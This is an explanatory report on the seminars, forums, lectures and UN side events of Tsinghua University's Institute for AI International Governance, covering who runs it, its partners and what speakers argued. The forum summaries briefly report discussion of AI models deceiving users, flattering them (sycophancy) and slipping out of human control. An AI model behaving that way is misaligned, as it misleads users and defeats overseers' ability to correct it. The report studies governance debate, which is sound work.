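# Seminars and Forums of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG)

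## What is Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and what events does it run?

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG; 清华大学人工智能国际治理研究院) is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its staff study how governments regulate artificial intelligence and how countries might cooperate on regulation, and they hold conferences, side events and lectures on the subject every year. Most public information about these events comes from the institute itself, and the rest comes from Chinese state media and a small amount of outside press coverage.

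Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020 as a university-level body, separate from its schools and departments. I-AIIG says on its overview page that it exists to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership abroad and to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. It is not a government office, but Tsinghua founded it partly to serve Chinese policy, which is useful context for understanding its events.

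I-AIIG's research focuses more on public administration than on technical safety. In October 2026 its home page featured three academic papers. One was about public attitudes to AI, and another was about why some governments adopt AI faster than others. According to the third, citizens contact their government less often when software answers them, and systems that learn from data deter them more than systems that follow fixed rules. The institute's longer reports cover topics such as shared computing infrastructure and ways to measure AI governance.

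### Who runs it

The dean is Xue Lan, a professor of public policy who specialises in science and technology. The two vice deans, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian, moderate many of the sessions. Xiao is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

Yang Bin, vice chair of the Tsinghua University Council, heads the institute's management committee, according to the Xinhua report *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026). The institute's English site has no heading for this committee, so its membership and powers are unclear. Yang's visible role is speaking for the university. He gave its opening address in Melbourne in 2025 and in Shanghai and Hong Kong in 2026.

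Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, chairs I-AIIG's Academic Committee. Its members include senior Chinese AI scientists such as Zhang Bo, Gao Wen and Ya-Qin Zhang, and one prominent foreigner, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI. Five of the first eight members listed gave keynote speeches at the 2023 annual forum, and Russell spoke at the 2025 forum.

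### Money and partners

The institute names no funders on its overview page. The best clue is an older menu on its Chinese site, with headings for "government projects", "company projects" and self-directed research, along with a "strategic cooperation and development committee". The first two headings suggest that both the state and businesses commission work from I-AIIG, but they come without names or sums, and a newer version of the menu no longer has them. These pages don't show how much of the budget comes from the university, ministries or companies.

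The institute's listed partners include the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge University and Carnegie Mellon University, where Xue took his doctorate. It also lists the United Nations Development Programme, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. Its closest recent tie is to the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm. The two signed a memorandum in 2025, and by May 2026 I-AIIG had announced a joint "UNU Hub" at Tsinghua for work on ethical and responsible AI.

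Companies are also involved in the events. The institute held its 2025 Shanghai forum at an Alibaba site. The organisers say the research institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom "supported" the 2026 forum, which could mean it provided money, speakers or only its logo.

### The annual forum

The institute's largest event is the annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum (人工智能合作与治理国际论坛), usually held in December. The first forum, on 18 and 19 December 2020, had 70 guests and more than 200 online participants, according to I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024). For the first three years, Tsinghua or the institute was the only host, and UNDP and later other UN agencies were "international supporting partners".

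Tsinghua began sharing the hosting in 2023, when it held the first joint edition with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). According to HKUST's *Organizers* (2023), the presidents of the two universities co-chaired the organising committee, and Xue co-chaired the academic committee with Harry Shum, who chairs HKUST's council. Hong Kong's secretary for innovation, technology and industry sat on an advisory committee.

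The group of hosts then grew to four. The November 2025 forum took place at the University of Melbourne, which co-hosted it with Tsinghua, HKUST and the National University of Singapore, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025). The most recent forum returned to HKUST on 2 December 2026, without Melbourne as a host. It had two high-level dialogues and four thematic sessions, according to a People's Daily report carried by Legal Daily, *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026).

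Outsiders can attend at least part of the forum. I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* lists a public lecture the day before the main programme, a public talk on AI and Indigenous languages midway through it, and a registration desk on both mornings. In earlier years the forum drew its largest audience online. The institute counted 3 million livestream views in 2021 and more than 7 million in 2022, though one person can account for several views and a view may last only a few seconds.

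### The Shanghai forum

Each July the institute also runs a forum of a day or less inside the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a large state-backed event in Shanghai. The 2026 forum was the fourth in a row, so the first was in 2023. The forum's title changes every year. The 2024 forum was about governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, as SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) reported.

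The UNU Hub and the International AI Governance Association co-organised the 2026 forum, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The China offices of UNDP and UNICEF supported it, as did UNESCO's regional office for East Asia. UN bodies also support the annual forum, and their involvement gives a Chinese university event international standing that would otherwise depend on who attends.

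I-AIIG's attendance figures do not appear to support its description of the 2026 forum as its "largest" as well as "most successful" at WAIC. It reported more than 300 people in the room and over 150,000 online views. A year earlier, I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) reported over 500 on-site registrations and nearly half a million livestream viewers. Registrations are not the same as attendance, but the online figures fell by more than two thirds.

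On-site registration suggests that people can sign up for the Shanghai forum, but the institute does not say in its reports whether anyone with a WAIC ticket can enter.

### Side events at UN meetings

These follow the UN's calendar and have no fixed number. In July 2025 the institute reported a side event in Geneva on autonomous vehicles, during the twentieth-anniversary meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. In 2026 it announced three:

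- On 6 July it co-hosted an official side event on AI safety at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its partner was the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation.
- At WSIS 2026 it took part in a session on turning a UN regulation for automated driving into practice.
- On 23 September it held a session at UNU's policy research centre in New York during the UN General Assembly.

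Entry to an event held alongside a UN meeting depends on that meeting's rules. For the Global Dialogue, organisations outside government had to obtain accreditation and register by 25 June, and individuals could not attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

### The lecture series, and a confusing name

The institute's online talks carry the English title "AI International Governance Forum". The annual conference is the "International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum". The two are easy to mix up, and a search for one will bring up the other. The quickest test is the number: the talks have episode numbers and the conference has a year. (There is a similar trap in Shanghai, where *From Consensus to Action* was the title of a report that Xue launched in 2025 and then of the whole forum in 2026.)

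The tenth episode took place on Zoom on 18 June 2026. The episodes do not appear to be held at regular intervals. Two professors from the American University of Paris spoke about protecting the digitised testimonies of victims of mass violence and then took questions. I-AIIG (2026) reported that staff and students from Tsinghua, the American University of Paris and universities in Indonesia attended, but did not say how they joined or whether the link was public. The talk was the first in a sub-series for winners of the Beruniy Prize, a UNESCO award for research on the ethics of AI that the institute had also won. The institute promised more of these talks in the following months.

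### Language

I-AIIG's reports on these events do not state the working language. The Melbourne agenda is entirely in English, and the UN side events have English titles. The June lecture, with speakers from Paris and listeners in three countries, was almost certainly in English. Shanghai is harder to judge because former Chinese officials and telecoms executives share the stage with British, American and UN guests. Visitors should expect Chinese there and may want to ask about interpretation beforehand.

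### How to follow the events

For someone who was not in the room, the written record is far better than the video.

| Event | Written record | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Annual forum | English agendas for 2022 to 2025; outcome reports listed for 2024 and 2025; a white paper on 2020 in Chinese and English | Livestreams in 2021 and 2022; no video section in the English archive |
| Shanghai forum | Long English news reports for 2025 and 2026 | Livestream in 2025 on Tsinghua's channels, Tencent Tech and Sohu Tech; no replay link in the institute's reports |
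| UN side events | News items on the institute's English home page | UN Web TV was the outlet for the Global Dialogue itself; no confirmed recording of the institute's side event |
| Lecture series | An English news report on the tenth episode | Live on Zoom; no replay link in the report |

The "Previous Forums" page of the English site, I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums*, is the place to start. It has the agendas and a separate section for outcome reports. The Chinese site has a page for every annual forum from 2020 to 2025, and a series called "international governance watch" (国际治理观察) that has no heading in the English menu. Recordings of the livestreams may well survive on Chinese video platforms, but the institute does not direct English readers to them.

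The outcome report on the Melbourne forum is dated 24 February 2026, about three months after the event, so a report on the Hong Kong forum of December 2026 may not arrive before the spring. Until then, the main accounts of the Hong Kong forum are in Chinese, from Xinhua and People's Daily. Both mostly cover the opening speeches and include almost nothing on what the panellists argued. Xinhua reported that the organisers released "several important research results" at the forum but did not name any.

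Small errors are common enough that dates are worth double-checking. For the Melbourne forum, the agenda is a safer source than the institute's report, which gives the opening date as "November 27 (Wednesday)", although that day was a Thursday. The report is also dated more than two weeks before the event.

### The official setting

Speakers at all these events refer to the same few initiatives and institutions. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. It calls for AI that is "people-centred" and serves good ends, and it holds that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, according to People's Daily's *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026). China presents this position to foreign guests at WAIC, which began in 2018 and is organised by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's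 central planning agency, with other state bodies. WAIC now doubles as a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", and Xi gave the keynote in July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate and wider body, which the UN established in 2025 for governments, companies, scholars and civil society to discuss AI governance. All 193 member states convened for its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where they had the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's multidisciplinary expert group, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. On 16 July, China and 28 other states signed the agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body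 based in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica's *AI Regional Forum* notes that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa but no major Western economy, and it traces the agreement's "people-centered approach" to Xi's 2023 initiative.

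## What has been argued at its annual international forum?

The annual forum has met seven times since 2020. The figures below come from I-AIIG for the first three years and mostly from the co-hosts after that. They are speaker counts in some years and livestream views in others, so they can't show whether the audience has grown.

| Date | Place | Hosts | Theme | Organisers' figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
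| 18–19 December 2020 | No venue given | I-AIIG | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World | 70 guests, over 200 online participants |
| 4–5 December 2021 | No venue given | Tsinghua | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System | Over 70 experts and representatives, over 500 participants, 3 million livestream views |
| 9–10 December 2022 | No venue given | Tsinghua | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future | Over 100 experts, over 7 million livestream views |
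| 8–9 December 2023 | Hong Kong | HKUST, Tsinghua | Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance | Over 50 experts and delegates, about 400 people on the first day |
| 2–3 December 2024 | Singapore | National University of Singapore (NUS), Tsinghua, HKUST | International Cooperation on AI Governance | 4 keynote speakers, 53 panellists |
| 26–28 November 2025 | Melbourne | University of Melbourne, Tsinghua, NUS, HKUST | Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits? | Nearly 100 experts |
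| 2 December 2026 | Hong Kong | HKUST, Tsinghua, NUS | Creating a trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI future together (translated) | None in the press reports |

### From a Tsinghua event to a shared one

The early forums mainly involved Chinese and UN participants. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021) lists five speakers in the main plenary of the 2021 forum: three Chinese academics, a UNDP official and Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist and academic member of the institute. Andrew Yao told the forum that AI theory should turn to powerful algorithms, computing power and privacy protection. He expected a balanced system of governance to make AI more useful and more secure.

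According to Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that ran one of the 2023 sessions, that year's move to Hong Kong made use of the city's position as a bridge between China and the rest of the world. Since then the host city has shaped much of the programme. In Singapore, the head of the country's media and technology regulator spoke at the opening, and the director of the country's AI safety institute sat on a panel. In Melbourne, all four speakers on the last panel came from the host university's computing school.

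Simon Chesterman, a vice provost of NUS, which was one of the new hosts, opened the 2024 forum by saying that discussions of AI governance are often too narrow, because they centre on the United States, Europe and China, and too shallow, because they stop at high-level principles. The forum was meant to correct both problems.

### Hong Kong, 2023: frontier AI safety

The 2023 forum took place about a month after China and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In HKUST's *AICG2023 booklet* (2023), the organisers listed the "safety and controllability" of powerful models among the open problems, along with privacy, fraud and disinformation. HKUST reported that the guests included a deputy director of Beijing's Liaison Office in Hong Kong, a deputy commissioner of the Chinese foreign ministry and representatives from the EU, Malaysia, Brazil and South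 Africa.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known voices on AI risk, gave a talk by video link on the second morning titled "Democratic Governance or Techno-Libertarianism for Managing Frontier AI Risks?". In a preview the day before, HKUST had said the talk would be about balancing the two, though the title seems to present them as alternatives.

That afternoon Concordia AI chaired a three-hour session on frontier AI safety with thirteen guests, and it also wrote the detailed account of the session. It was not a neutral judge of the forum, which it called "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China". But its summary is the best record of an argument about advanced AI at any of the seven forums, because it attributes most claims to named people.

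Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, opened the session. He said that large models show unexpected abilities but also invent facts, lack robustness and have no self-awareness. He considered both rules against misuse and technical measures necessary. For the long term, he proposed a "third generation" of AI. The first generation, in his scheme, relied on knowledge that people wrote down, and the second learned from data. The third would combine the two approaches to make AI robust and interpretable. On this view, the safety problem lies in the basic design of current AI, and better rules alone won't solve it. The industry has since kept building on the kind of large models he criticised.

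Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, wanted governance to cover a model's whole life cycle and included existential risks among the dangers. He predicted that aligning AI models, or getting them to act on human values, would one day take more computing power than training them, and concluded that developers should spend more on alignment.

Zhou's prediction is hard to check because developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Whether it comes true could also depend on how one counts the work that follows a model's initial training, since much of that work makes the model both more capable and better behaved. More spending would not guarantee progress on every kind of safety. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

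Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic presented its AI Safety Levels, which require stricter security and stronger evidence of safety as models become more capable and risks increase. This idea spread, at least on paper, and companies including some from China made commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, and that other signatories' compliance was uneven. In December 2024, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others made a separate set of Chinese self-regulatory commitments, which covered risk management teams, rigorous model testing and safety research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

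Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that the most capable models may be unsuitable for open-sourcing, which lets anyone download and modify them. He granted that openness has benefits and that keeping models closed would not guarantee safety, and he thought some form of oversight was necessary in both cases. Chinese companies have since become the main source of powerful open models, so his warning applies to China more now than when he gave it.

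The panellists agreed that testing models is important but that existing tests are weak. Some thought frontier AI gives attackers an advantage over defenders, which calls for several layers of defence.

The second half of the session was about governments. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist from Shanghai, argued that technical alignment can't replace oversight by many parties, including outside auditors. He also called the lack of a clear definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) an "emergency". Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a think tank, proposed that countries agree on goals such as peace and prosperity before coordinating strategies and standards.

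Angela Zhang, a specialist in Chinese law at the University of Hong Kong, said that geopolitical tension hinders this plan because it leads countries to regulate AI too little. This is probably because each government fears that strict rules will hold back its own companies while a rival's companies advance. Chen Qi, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wanted expert communities to keep working together from the bottom up. He and Zhang agreed that political rhetoric had to move away from competitive ideas such as export controls and towards common interests.

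Later events have supported their diagnosis more than their remedy. Export controls have continued, although China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026. According to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic" about it.

### The "Best Practices" draft

The session closed with the release of a draft report in Chinese, "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety", co-written by I-AIIG, Concordia AI, Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center and the AI governance centre of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The draft listed practices that developers of frontier models might adopt and discussed relevant policies in China and abroad. Concordia AI was collecting comments from experts and planned to release a public version in 2024.

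It is unclear whether that version appeared. The closest successor is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Lab published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems, and the two organisations also published results from their own risk evaluations, as AI Frontiers reported. The framework may or may not have grown out of the 2023 draft. I-AIIG does not appear among its publishers, which suggests the more technical work continued without the institute.

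### Singapore, 2024: red lines and whose values

The outcome report by Koh, Norhashim and colleagues, *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*, is the fullest published record of any of these events. It gives the number of panels as nine but summarises ten. It attributes most arguments to "the panel", so readers can rarely tell who made a point or whether anyone objected.

Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, moderated the panel on AI safety. The speakers included Xue Lan; Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; the director of Singapore's AI safety institute; and the chief technology officer of Britain's. An official from the EU's AI Office sent a video. The panel discussed deception by AI models and two traits that could contribute to it, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances).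 One proposal was for global "red lines" that would set limits on acceptable risk.

In 2025, the panel hoped for a universally accepted definition of AI safety, a joint global safety project, and systematic ways of dealing with chemical, biological and cyber risks. A year later, there was still no such definition.

Another panel, on international cooperation, favoured regulating the uses of AI instead of the underlying algorithms, to encourage innovation. This approach is hard to reconcile with red lines. A rule for AI in hospitals or banks can deal with faults in those settings, but a model that deceives its users may do so in any setting, so a limit on deception would have to apply to the model itself. The outcome report includes both ideas but does not compare them.

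Two other panels discussed testing. One found that fixed tests soon become obsolete and that safety research relies too much on trial and error, without a theory of when models fail. It called for testing AI agents, which act with some independence, in closed environments before release. The other pointed out that a model can pass rigorous checks and still do harm once a company builds it into a badly designed product. One suggested remedy was insurance that prices this risk.

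Guo Yike, HKUST's provost, gave the most concrete talk. He said that work on Hong Kong's first GPT system began after the 2023 forum. The hardware was difficult to buy because Hong Kong was on an embargo list. "Aligning AI with human values" also required his team to make a political decision, before any technical one, about which values the system should follow. Adopting the principles behind GPT risked a conflict with Chinese national policy, while adopting Beijing's standards could undermine the "two systems" half of "one country, two systems". Koh and colleagues mention technical work and talks with the government, but not what the developers decided.

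Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer and Turing Award winner, said that national security increasingly depends on the security of all nations, and that countries tend to project their own faults onto others. He thought scientists could help because their work depends on openness. The panel on AI in government warned that chatbots could replace too much human contact in public services, and speakers there called for "digital fasting".

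### Melbourne, 2025: Chernobyl, seat belts and present harms

The Melbourne forum opened on Thursday 27 November, the day after a public lecture by Chesterman.

The main disagreement was in the plenary, where Stuart Russell spoke first. In I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025), he describes current models as opaque black boxes that are increasingly hard to predict and verify. He set out three routes for policy:

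- **Product regulation**, which would treat AI systems like other products.
- **High-risk oversight** of the kind that governments apply to medicines and nuclear power. In those industries a company generally has to show that something is safe before it can sell or operate it.
- **A fundamental redesign** of AI, so that people could verify that a system is aligned.

If developers keep deploying systems they don't fully understand, Russell said, there will be serious accidents, "perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl".

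Chesterman pointed to two paradoxes. Developers warn of existential risk while pushing the technology forward, and companies say they welcome regulation but often resist concrete proposals. He compared good governance to seat-belt laws, saying that such safety infrastructure makes high speed possible.

Jeannie Paterson, a co-founder of the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), argued that "real and present risks" need attention. She said that AI is now very easy to deploy and that its effects on young people's mental health and on jobs need study. She rejected the idea that regulation hinders innovation.

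All three want regulation, but they disagree about what it is for. Chesterman's seat belt lets a driver keep going fast, but it makes sense in a car whose engineering people understand, and Russell objects that nobody understands how the AI systems work. His nuclear comparison implies that some systems should not run until their makers can show they are safe, and his third route implies that the current design may have to be abandoned. Chesterman's analogy works for accidents that society can survive and learn from, but it is much weaker for one on the scale of Chernobyl.

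Paterson and Russell differ over where the danger comes from. If it comes from a few very powerful systems, licensing their developers could deal with much of it. But such licensing would miss most of the harm if the danger comes from thousands of cheap and careless uses, and consumer, employment and child protection law would then matter more. A government could do both, but with limited money and staff it would have to decide which to do first.

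Two other speakers' positions were further from Russell's. Gong Ke, a senior Chinese engineer and science administrator, presented China's "AI+ Action Plan" of August 2025, which aims for widespread adoption of intelligent applications by 2027. Celine Yunya Song of HKUST said the challenge was that AI becomes deeply embedded in institutions and cultures, not that it is too intelligent to deploy. I-AIIG reports no exchange between the speakers, so it is unclear whether Russell answered either of them.

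The shorter account on Tsinghua University's site, *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 held*, leaves out the Chernobyl warning, in which a speaker predicted a disaster. It mentions only "regulatory approaches for high-risk systems" among the topics.

One of the seven panels was about AI safety. Its moderator came from Globethics, an ethics organisation, and its speakers were a university learning-technology manager, a Tsinghua public policy scholar, a legal affairs director at Microsoft and an engineering lecturer. Unlike the Singapore panel, it had nobody from a government safety institute. According to the agenda, the panel would produce a shared map of the main risks with proposed actions. Globethics' *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025) says the speakers contributed to such a map, but does not describe any of its risks or actions.

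### Hong Kong, December 2026

The full theme of the latest forum adds "global cooperation and governance in an age of human-AI symbiosis". 谢 reported that Harry Shum of HKUST said the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. Shum wanted general principles turned into clear laws, lines of responsibility and practical standards, and he recommended Hong Kong as the place to build agreement on them.

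Paul Lam, Hong Kong's secretary for justice, made a similar case for the city. He also hosted what the organisers called the first Hong Kong lecture on the rule of law and global AI governance, where he called for rules that serve both innovation and the public interest. According to the People's Daily report in Legal Daily, Yang Bin said Tsinghua had helped universities across China build more than 70,000 courses that use AI and had led work on national standards. NUS's vice provost for educational innovation asked how universities can teach students to use AI well and still think independently.

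The topics of the high-level dialogues included the new landscape of global AI governance, and AI literacy and cognitive development. Speakers came from mainland China, Singapore, Britain and international organisations. The press reports do not name the speakers or give the titles of the four thematic sessions or of the research released that day.

### From frontier risk to law and education

The 2023 and 2025 programmes give session times, which allows a rough comparison. For 2026, only the topics reported in the press are available.

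| Forum | Loss of control or catastrophic risk | Inclusion, law and education |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A three-hour session on frontier AI safety and Bengio's half-hour talk | Six hours on digital humanities and education, over two hours on sustainable development, two 20-minute talks on law |
| 2025 | Russell's short address and part of a one-hour safety panel | Five hours: universities, AI literacy, human development, cultural bias and Indigenous languages |
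| 2026 | None reported | Law, education, child well-being and AI literacy, alongside global governance |

HKUST's *Schedule* (2023) shows that education had more hours than frontier safety even in 2023, though the education sessions were in smaller rooms and the safety session was in the lecture theatre. So the forum was never mainly about catastrophic risk, but specialists now have less time to discuss it in detail. The 2025 safety panel may have spent little of its hour on extreme risks, since I-AIIG's agenda described it in terms of "real-world AI safety risks" and "sector-specific experiences". The ticket page, CAIDE's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*, nevertheless described the whole conference as about the importance of ensuring AI safety.

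The 2026 row is the least certain. The forum's theme includes the word "safe", and a speaker on global governance could easily have raised loss of control without a reporter mentioning it.

This is probably partly because the specialists found another venue. In July 2024 Concordia AI held its own Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC in Shanghai, using the same name as the 2023 session, and it advertised another safety forum there in July 2026.

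## What has been said at its Shanghai forums, UN events and lectures?

I-AIIG's own Shanghai forum on 4 July 2024 was also about frontier AI. The series began in 2023, but there seems to be no public account of that year's speakers or topics.

### Shanghai, 2024: Andrew Yao on safety research

In his keynote, "Research Directions in AI Safety Governance", Yao listed informational, physical and biological risks from large models, and then existential threats, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). His examples were mostly about data. He said that large models tend to retain private information and that research on protecting users' privacy was still at an early stage.

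Yao named "Beneficial AGI" and "Provably Safe AGI" as approaches to the theory of AI safety. The first usually refers to Stuart Russell's proposal for machines designed to be uncertain about what people want, so that they let people correct them. The second refers to systems whose designers can prove mathematically that they will stay within set limits. Companies don't build today's large models in either way, so Yao was describing a long research programme.

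The two accounts of the speech differ on what he thought was urgent. According to I-AIIG, it was research on alignment and evaluation, and a governance framework suited to China. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reported that he also said regulations on "super-large-scale models" were urgently needed. He may well have meant both, since regulators need reliable tests to tell whether a company has complied.

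I-AIIG reports no direct reply to Yao, and the next two speakers discussed other topics. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, described governance as a stack with values at the bottom, followed by human behaviour, incentives and institutions, then policies and standards, with laws at the top. Guo Yike of HKUST, who appeared as an AI-generated avatar, talked about controlling and auditing access to sensitive data.

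On the panel, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risk at a Canadian think tank, wanted binding worldwide agreements under the UN, so that some countries could not undermine the others. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said countries had to deal with governance at home first. He said American academics lack computing power and have few ways into policy-making, while Chinese scholars play a larger part. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they imply different first steps. A treaty could take many years, and it would still need independent experts in each country who can check what companies do.

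The two company speakers put development first. Liu Jiaqi of Huawei said there was broad agreement on speeding up AI, with governance to safeguard it. Gu Dengchen of Alibaba wanted industry to have a larger role, though he also called the alignment of large models a fundamental problem that countries share. Gao Qiqi, who had spoken in Hong Kong the year before, named loss of control, unemployment and disorder as the three main risks.

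### Shanghai, 2025: China and the United States

A year later, the main safety debate at WAIC took place outside I-AIIG's forum. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counted 16 forums on safety and governance at the conference, one more than in 2024. It also described the first WAIC plenary explicitly about safety, where Xue Lan took part alongside Yao, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The plenary was organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. I-AIIG also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, held under the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what.

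I-AIIG's own forum, on 27 July, was about "win-win cooperation and joint governance". The main event was a conversation between Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, and Craig Mundie, a former research and strategy chief at Microsoft. Mundie expected AI to develop from a tool that people control into an "intelligent partner", and he wanted stable arrangements between China and the United States to reduce misunderstandings. Cui asked both sides to give up zero-sum thinking. I-AIIG reports that the two men agreed competition could coexist with shared governance.

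(Mundie is also supposed to have said that informal US-Chinese talks on AI began soon after Henry Kissinger "first met" Chinese leaders. He presumably meant a late meeting about AI, since Kissinger first went to Beijing in 1971.)

Neither man held office, so they could agree more easily but could not make commitments on anyone's behalf. I-AIIG's account doesn't cover chip controls or which safety information the two countries might exchange, the points on which such cooperation would be hard.

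Before that conversation, Xue had presented a report, *From Consensus to Action*, on how to make global governance more inclusive. It describes agreement on principles as fragile, enforcement as weak and execution as uneven. Its recommendations include agile governance, wider international networks and "security zones" in which the major powers would cooperate. The security zones are the most specific proposal, and Xue returned to them in Geneva a year later.

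Marwala said by video that the institute's new memorandum with his university laid the foundation for a UN AI centre. The visible result so far is the UNU Hub.

Speakers at the roundtable were blunter. John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association (IAGA), said the United States was fixated on winning, Europe held discussions and China built frameworks, with little coordination among them. Nicole Wong, an adviser to Malaysia's deputy prime minister, said the main gap was inclusiveness. Scams, deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure cross borders, she said, but rules remain uneven. Cyrus Hodes, an AI investor, came closer than anyone else at the forum to Yao's subject of the year before. He thought machines might soon surpass human cognition and called governance the most pressing issue of the time.

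### Shanghai, 2026: from principles to practice

The 18 July 2026 forum took its title from Xue's 2025 report. Xue opened the main dialogue by saying that the question was no longer whether to govern AI but how to do so in a practical and coordinated way. He cited the UN scientific panel's first report and the UN Global Dialogue held earlier that month.

The answers were broad calls for more cooperation, more capacity-building and national rules that work together. I-AIIG attributes most of them to "participants" as a group. The speakers included a former president of Mongolia, officials from UNICEF and the UN's industrial development agency, and, in a later session, the American technology analyst Paul Triolo, but readers can't tell what any of them said.

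Alexander De Croo, the head of UNDP, gave the only speech with a clear argument. He wanted to judge AI by whether it improves healthcare, schooling, farming and access to reliable information in poorer countries, not by technical breakthroughs alone. Those improvements require long-term spending on infrastructure and institutions.

The timetable left little room for debate. The forum ran from 9:00 to 12:15, according to I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026). It included opening speeches, a keynote, three discussions with 16 panellists in total, and the launch of at least six reports and programmes.

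That notice also lists Huawei as a co-organiser, but I-AIIG's report on the event, published five days later, does not. A Huawei vice president spoke on the panel about China's contribution to global governance. I-AIIG hosts another of the organisers, the UNU Hub, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), so the Hub is not an outside partner.

### The World AI Capacity Index

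Xue presented the most ambitious of the launches, a consultation draft of a World AI Capacity Index. The draft defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. In principle, a country with many chips would therefore score badly if it produced little lasting value with them.

The index has six dimensions. Knowledge creation, technology diffusion and value generation cover development, while strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning cover governance. Adaptive learning presumably means how well a government revises its rules as it learns. Most rankings of national AI strength leave governance out or treat it separately, so the draft's main novelty is combining it with development.

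The institute found large differences in capability across 92 countries and concluded that AI is developing faster than governance in many of them. It also found that regulatory institutions and participation in international standards were unevenly spread.

An index like this usually combines indicators for each dimension by converting them to a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. A development agency could use it to see that one country lacks computing power while another lacks regulators, and repeat the exercise later to look for progress. I-AIIG's announcement includes no weights, scores or ranking, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the draft compares countries.

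The headline finding, that AI development is outpacing governance, is harder to support with such a method. Suppose a country scores 70 for technology diffusion and 50 for regulatory capacity, where 100 is the score of the best country in the sample. The country is closer to the leader in technology than in regulation, but its regulators could still be adequate, or even the leader's could be far behind the technology. To show that governance is lagging, the institute would need a separate standard for how much governance a given level of AI requires, and none has been agreed.

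A high score also wouldn't mean that a country's AI is safe. The definition of capacity ends with creating value, and companies can create a great deal of value with systems they don't fully control. A count of laws and agencies shows that a government has the means to regulate, but not that the rules work. National totals are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because one badly controlled frontier model could matter more than everything else in the index.

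Coverage is another limit, because about a hundred of the UN's 193 member states are missing. These probably include many of the countries with the least data and the greatest need for help. China is presumably among the 92 included, which would mean the institute is grading its own country.

### The framework for AI agents

At the same forum, Zhu Xufeng launched version 1.0 of an Agent Safety Governance Framework. Zhu is dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management and heads its Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance. That centre appears to have produced the framework, so I-AIIG hosted the launch but probably didn't do the research.

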